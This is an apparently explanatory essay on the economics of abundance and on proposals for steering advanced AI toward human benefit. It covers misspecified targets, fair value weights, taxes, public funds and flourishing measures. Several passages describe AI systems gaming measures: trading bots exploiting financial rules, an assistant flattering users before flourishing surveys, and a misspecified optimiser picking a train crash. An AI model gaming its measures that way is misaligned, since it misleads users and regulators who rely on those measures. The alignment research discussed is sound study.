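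The source of the money doesn't make the argument for more housing wrong, and The New Republic accepts that the idea of abundance doesn't require anyone to promote AI. The speed of the data centres is a stronger objection. When a country removes general obstacles to building, the projects that go ahead are likely to be those with the richest backers, much as Clara got the medicine by outbidding Dan.

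Altman said in November that there must be "no room for debate" that people, not AI, control the future. That leaves open which people he means. A company whose systems could supply everyone's needs could also refuse to, so anyone who depended on it would have plenty only as long as its owners agreed. They would have less bargaining power than the workers Marx described, who could live only with the permission of those who owned the land and machinery, but whose labour the owners needed.

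### A direction for poor and blocked economies

Frankel objects in Social Europe that abundance is "analytically imprecise". Land is limited, so a city must still choose between a park and a factory, or between single-family homes and high-rises, and calling for abundance doesn't settle which to choose. He would prefer to aim for "competent capacity", meaning a government that can plan and finish projects, and to leave the choices to ordinary economics, which considers trade-offs and side effects.

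But Frankel agrees with Klein and Thompson about what is wrong. He calls it absurd that socially useful projects take decades in the United States, and he approves of a California law of October 2025 that makes it easier to get permits for high-density housing within half a mile of a major railway station. The law addresses a specific shortage by removing a specific obstacle in specific places, so a supporter of abundance could have proposed it without solving any of the problems above.

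The best defence of "abundance" as an objective is that people who have very little can know which direction to move in without agreeing on the exact goal. A village without electricity or clean water doesn't need to settle the theory of wellbeing first. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists will all want it to have a pump and a power line, and so would Hickel. An extra dollar also seems to do more for people with little, and in Neth's model maximising a single good helped those who had started with little of everything.

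The advice becomes less reliable as people get richer and the goods become less basic. Lindsey quotes his colleague Matthew Yglesias, who says making alcohol more abundant would be easy but bad, and thinks the spread of sports gambling has probably done harm. The journalist Adrian Wooldridge goes further and wants an "anti-abundance agenda" against addictive food and entertainment. Lindsey responds that the movement should keep to core goods, such as housing and energy, where an identifiable bottleneck holds back supply and raises prices.

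Some bottlenecks protect people. Frankel defends zoning rules that stop someone from building a factory beside existing homes, and says that a family's wish to keep its view deserves some weight, but he objects when one family's concern becomes a veto over everyone else. People who want to build more have to distinguish protections such as a rule against poisonous fumes from rules that let any neighbour hold up a block of flats for ten years. That requires asking who gains and who loses from each project.

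Treating abundance as a direction also requires a stopping point. Keynes put it where people would rather do something else with their time, and Rawls put it where a society can maintain fair institutions. A poor country is far from both points, so the difference between them hardly affects what it should do next. The difference matters a great deal in a rich country where nearly everyone has the basket. Having more is no longer a good enough reason to build something there, so people who want to build it have to explain its purpose.

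## Proposals for directing advanced AI toward human benefit

A country that has decided what it wants more of still has to get its firms and AI systems to pursue it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

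Direct alignment can fail because operators don't know what they want, because they can't convey it to the system, or because the system turns the right goal into the wrong actions. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted wants his résumé-screening program to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and reproduces the bias he wanted to avoid. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. It succeeds but also makes politics more polarised, and Mark leaves it running.

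Better engineering could fix Ted's program but not Mark's, which already does what its operator wants. Korinek and Balwit therefore treat social alignment largely as a governance problem. Ideally, society would give the system a complete ranking of outcomes, but they consider that unattainable and settle for a partial ranking, which leaves some choices undecided. Progress on direct alignment alone could do harm, since a perfectly obedient AI would have helped Purdue sell more OxyContin.

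### When the target leaves something out

Even an operator who wants to benefit everyone has to give the system a target, and the target will probably omit something. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how much harm the omission does. In their model, people always want more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. The system's target rises with some of these attributes and ignores at least one, and the system maximises that target within the resource limits.

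If this process settles, every ignored attribute will be at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise something in the target. That may be tolerable if the lowest value isn't very bad. But the main theorem shows that, for any level of utility, however low, full optimisation will eventually push utility below it if an ignored attribute can fall far enough.

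The theorem covers every target that omits something, whatever route the system takes, provided that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for people. This condition typically holds where extra units of a good become less valuable or harder to produce. If people could always swap a unit of beauty for a unit of happiness without loss, a system could maximise happiness forever and leave the total unchanged.

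Neth's model of happiness and beauty meets the condition. When beauty could not fall below zero, maximising happiness alone gave a total of about 4.25. If beauty has no lower limit, cutting it from 0 to −100 frees only enough resources to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32. A system that maximises happiness will still make that cut, and the total falls to about −96.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a content platform whose designers equally value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diverse content and the community's wellbeing. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure, so the designers include only those two in the system's target. The table shows one path the system could take from a feed that starts out diverse.

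| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Target | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The target helps at first and does harm later, so designers who tested the feed only in its early stages would conclude that they had chosen a good target. The loss is limited in this case because nothing can fall below zero.

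One remedy is to forbid the system to change anything the target leaves out, so that every gain in the target is a real gain. But in this example, a feed that couldn't change diversity or wellbeing would stay at 18.8 because it would have no spare resources to use. Things that nobody has listed are also hard to hold constant.

The other remedy is to keep revising the target so that it contains whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it takes. In the first row of the table, that means revenue and engagement quality. By the second row, all four add equal value for the resources they take, so the designers should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its target. If the system might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off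 immediately.

Combining the remedies does better still. At each step, the designers let the system trade off only the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value, and hold the rest fixed. In the model, this eventually reaches the best possible outcome, which is 20 for the platform.

A target that includes everything people value can still produce poor results if it gives those things the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies such targets. Suppose the platform's target covers all four goods but counts revenue ten times as heavily as each of the others. Maximising it produces about 9.9 units of revenue and about 1 unit of each of the other three. The total, 12.8, is worse than if the target had left out two of the goods.

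Cross and colleagues prove that for any Pareto-efficient combination of attributes, including the one people like least, there is a target that rises with every attribute and leads to that combination. Negishi's weights play a similar role in a market.

The proof shows that such targets exist, not that training is likely to produce one. A target that is nearly right everywhere is also safe. If the value it gives each outcome is within one point of the true value, maximising it leads to an outcome at most two points worse than the best available. The danger comes from a large error in an outcome that nobody checked. In another of Cross and colleagues' examples, a system controls two railway switches. It assigns three of the four possible settings the same values people do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash, and so it will choose that setting.

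### Correcting prices and sharing capital

The least radical way to direct AI is to keep markets and change the prices and incomes that firms respond to. Suppose one way of ranking posts earns Mark $10 million and does $6 million of harm to other people, while another earns him $7 million and does $1 million of harm. A directly aligned AI will choose the first. If the government taxes Mark by the amount of the harm, he keeps $4 million from the first and $6 million from the second, so the AI will choose the second. The tax makes the better option for society also the better one for Mark, so nobody has to reprogram the AI.

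*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) suggests higher taxes on "human-antagonistic" activity, such as addictive products and manipulative social media. A tax office would need to measure the harm, and a capable AI would be good at finding gaps between the measure and the actual harm. The paper warns that trading bots may exploit financial rules in this way while technically obeying them.

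Correct prices would not help Dan outbid Clara for the medicine, so this proposal also needs a way to spread purchasing power. In the earlier example of an automated economy, 90 wage earners end up with 5% of all spending and 10 owners of capital with 95%. A public fund could own part of the capital and pay everyone an equal dividend. It would have to own about 53% of the capital for the wage earners to have half of all spending, and about 64% to restore their original 60%. Taxing capital income at those rates and sharing the revenue equally would have the same effect if the tax didn't discourage investment.

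A fund could build its stake gradually. If every company gave it new shares each year equal to 1% of the company, it would own 53% of each after about 74 years. At 3% a year it would take about 25 years. A government that waited until wages had collapsed might therefore have to rely on taxes for decades. Unlike a tax, a fund would also give the public shareholder votes, and the public could use them to support the clean process over the dirty one in Hart and Zingales's model.

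Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, although more people worked part-time. The payment is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, so the finding is weak evidence about the effects of a dividend large enough to replace wages. In the American cash trial, which paid much more, the gains in wellbeing did not last.

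The proposal's main weakness is political, because governments can cut the payments. In 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, Alaska's governor cut the dividend to about half of what the usual formula would have paid. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' work might make deeper cuts, as expected under the gradual disempowerment argument. National funds also exclude people in other countries, so an American fund would owe nothing to a call-centre worker in Manila whose job an American company had automated.

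### Richer models of value

Dividends would give more people a say in what firms produce, but their choices could still lead them into traps like TikTok's. AI developers face the same problem as economists because both often infer what people value from what they choose. In a standard model, the probability that someone picks an option is proportional to e^(*βU*), where *U* is the option's expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If *β* is zero, choices are random. If *β* is 1 and two options have expected utilities of 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time.

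This model allows for random mistakes but not predictable ones, so someone who opens Instagram every night at midnight and regrets it every morning looks like someone who values scrolling at midnight. This is hard to fix. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result showing that behaviour alone cannot rule out even the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. Any method that infers values from choices therefore has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

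Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that some of these values may have no common scale, and that preferences change. They want developers to align each system with standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant. Meeting such standards doesn't mean granting every request, just as a good doctor doesn't prescribe whatever a patient asks for. They think everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate its standards. Different systems could then serve different purposes without anyone having to add up all of humanity's preferences, an advantage Hayek also saw in markets.

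*Full-Stack Alignment* extends this approach to companies, markets and governments. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure in a recommendation system, then a count of daily users in a company report, and finally quarterly revenue in the stock market. They propose "thick models of value", which record why people care about something and how it fits with other things they care about. These models would separate lasting values from impulses, addictions and slogans without dictating what anyone should value.

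The most developed example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*. The researchers used a language model to interview people about what they would pay attention to when deciding, for example, how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people who first said the response should quote the Bible came to focus on whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged which values would be wiser to follow in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map of values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair.

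That is encouraging evidence about how to decide what a chatbot should say. It doesn't show that the chatbot improves its users' lives, and the method has not been used to divide scarce resources among people competing for them. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

Their proposal for markets goes further. An AI-powered intermediary would negotiate on behalf of thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much it helped them flourish by their own values. Bargaining together would give users more power. The company would no longer gain by keeping users on their phones, unless that helped them. But users would still have to fund the intermediary, and one for people like Clara could pay more for each improvement than one for people like Dan. Companies would therefore still have the most reason to help the rich, unless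 purchasing power was spread more evenly.

Thick models also require someone to decide what counts as a value. Klingefjord's method excludes slogans and anything people want only as a means, such as money. But someone may sincerely believe that following the Bible is the value, and that describing it in terms of mentors weakens it. A system that classed this belief as a slogan would favour one view of what makes a life good, which Rawls wanted governments to avoid.

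### Aiming for enough

Other proposals would abandon maximisation. The economist Kate Raworth pictures the goal as a doughnut. People in the hole lack essentials such as food, housing or a political voice, and an economy that goes past the outer edge damages the climate and other natural systems. The aim is to get everyone into the ring, and output may rise or fall along the way. Advanced AI would then be directed to fill these shortfalls while staying within the environmental limits.

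AI researchers have proposed something similar for individual systems. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" picks at random from, for example, the best 10% of actions, instead of always taking the best one. Cross and colleagues favour research into such designs because heavy optimisation makes an imperfect target dangerous. On the content platform, a system that stopped once revenue and engagement quality had both reached 6 would leave the total at 19.5, compared with 18.8 at the start. The designers would not need to know that 5 was ideal, because any stopping point between 3 and 6.4 improves on the original feed.

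In 2018, Daniel O'Neill and colleagues compared about 150 countries and found that none met its people's basic needs at a level of resource use the planet could sustain for everyone. They estimated that the world could probably provide nutrition, sanitation and electricity to all within those limits. But unless countries became more efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, goals such as high life satisfaction would take two to six times the sustainable level of resource use.

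Estimates of how much production the world needs differ greatly. In 2024, Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan calculated that 30% of current global energy and material use could give 8.5 billion people decent living standards, including healthcare, schooling, a fridge and a phone. In 2021, Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, calculated that the world economy would have to grow at least fivefold to reduce global poverty to Denmark's level, counting anyone who lives on less than $30 a day as poor. Hickel and Sullivan use a lower standard than Roser, whose poverty line reflects what rich countries consider poor, and they assume that economies switch from making luxuries to providing these essentials.

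Defenders of growth add that it has paid for much of the progress so far. Economic growth in China has helped nearly 800 million people out of extreme poverty since around 1980. Rich countries' incomes also fund research on vaccines and medicines that poorer countries later use. Advocates of post-growth policies mostly accept that poor countries need to grow, and they direct their proposals at rich ones. The dispute is then largely about whether poor countries could still grow quickly if the rich countries that buy their exports stopped growing, and whether those rich countries could keep funding pensions and hospitals.

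Limits on environmental damage are easier to defend than limits on economic output. A cap on carbon emissions restricts a coal plant but not a better translation program, whereas a cap on GDP could restrict both. Many post-growth economists would agree, since they want governments to stop pursuing growth, not to ban it.

Competition makes it hard to keep an AI to a target of "enough". If one company's AI stops once it meets its target and a rival's keeps going, the rival is likely to earn more and attract more investment. The limit therefore has to apply to every competitor, perhaps across borders, unless customers prefer the company that stops.

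### Making flourishing the target

Paying companies for flourishing requires a way to measure it, and some researchers would make that measure the goal. In 2017 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a short questionnaire on happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships, with further questions on financial security. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, released in 2025, adapted this approach to language models and added faith and spirituality as a seventh dimension. Other language models judge many of the answers, so the benchmark measures whether advice looks likely to help and cannot show how people fare after following it.

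The benchmark combines its seven scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a low score on any dimension more than an ordinary average does. A model that scores 90 on six dimensions and 30 on faith gets about 77 overall, but would get 90 if faith were not included. A religious user may think the lower score is right, while an atheist may see nothing missing, and more careful measurement would not settle their disagreement.

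Experts could set the weights, but they would be deciding what a good life is for everyone else. Weights set by voters would have more legitimacy but might impose the majority's view of faith or family on the rest. Letting each user set their own would respect differences between people, but an official comparing two policies would still have to decide how much one person's flourishing counts against another's.

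Companies could game the measure in several ways once money depended on it. A company could recruit recently bereaved people, whose ratings would probably have recovered anyway. Its assistant could flatter users before each survey. The assistant could also teach them to expect less, so that they rated the same life more highly, as Sen thought had happened to the widows near Calcutta.

The United States used to reward job training agencies partly for how many trainees had a job on the day they left the programme. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that agencies timed trainees' departures to improve their figures, for example by keeping unemployed trainees enrolled after their training had ended.

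An independent body could prevent some of this by giving an assistant to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who didn't receive it. But the effects may be small. Six weeks without Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and a trial would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably. A large company could afford this, though it might have to repeat the trial for every new model. The trial also wouldn't show whether an assistant had improved people's lives or lowered their expectations.

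Flourishing surveys are more trustworthy when nobody's income depends on them, because companies have less reason to game them. A regulator could use the surveys to spot problems, then investigate and change the rules. This follows Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep revising the target.

### When to apply values

All four proposals have to bring values into an AI system's decisions at some point. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that training a system on exactly what its users care about can backfire. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case can be fatal, whereas a false alarm is mostly an inconvenience, so they assumed that users wanted errors on pneumonia cases to count 99 times as much as other errors.

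The researchers trained one version of the model with that weighting. They trained another with all errors counted equally, then applied the weighting to its predictions. On the users' weighted standard, where lower scores are better, the first version averaged 0.805 over five runs and the second averaged 0.749, about 7% better.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two tasks, learning what an X-ray shows and choosing what to report. With only two possible diagnoses, the 99-to-1 weighting turns a 50% probability of pneumonia into a prediction of 99%, and a 90% probability into 99.9%. Training with those weights therefore does little to reward telling two such patients apart. Training without them rewards the distinction more, and the model's users can still decide to err on the side of caution. In the theory, weighting can also strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities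 are extreme.

The adjusted model also had a lower weighted loss, on average, in six other comparisons, which covered other chest conditions and everyday images. Final decisions improved less consistently. Decisions about pneumonia improved by about 6% on the users' scale, but those about an enlarged heart and about infiltration, a cloudy area in the lungs, did not improve. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

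The study supports keeping values out of the learning stage in some tasks, provided that someone applies them before the system makes a decision. When the researchers trained a model without the weights and never applied them, it did worse by the users' standard than the model trained with them. Applying the weights after training also lets a hospital that later thinks 99 to 1 is too cautious change the ratio without retraining the model.

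The result may not carry over to systems that act on their own. An X-ray model produces a probability, and a doctor can apply the hospital's values before anyone is treated. An AI that runs a company may take thousands of actions with no pause for anyone to adjust its judgement. Its developers could try to build in such a pause by having one part of the system forecast what each plan would do and another choose between the plans, but the study did not test that. The researchers also chose the 99-to-1 ratio themselves, so they did not have to deal with users who disagreed.
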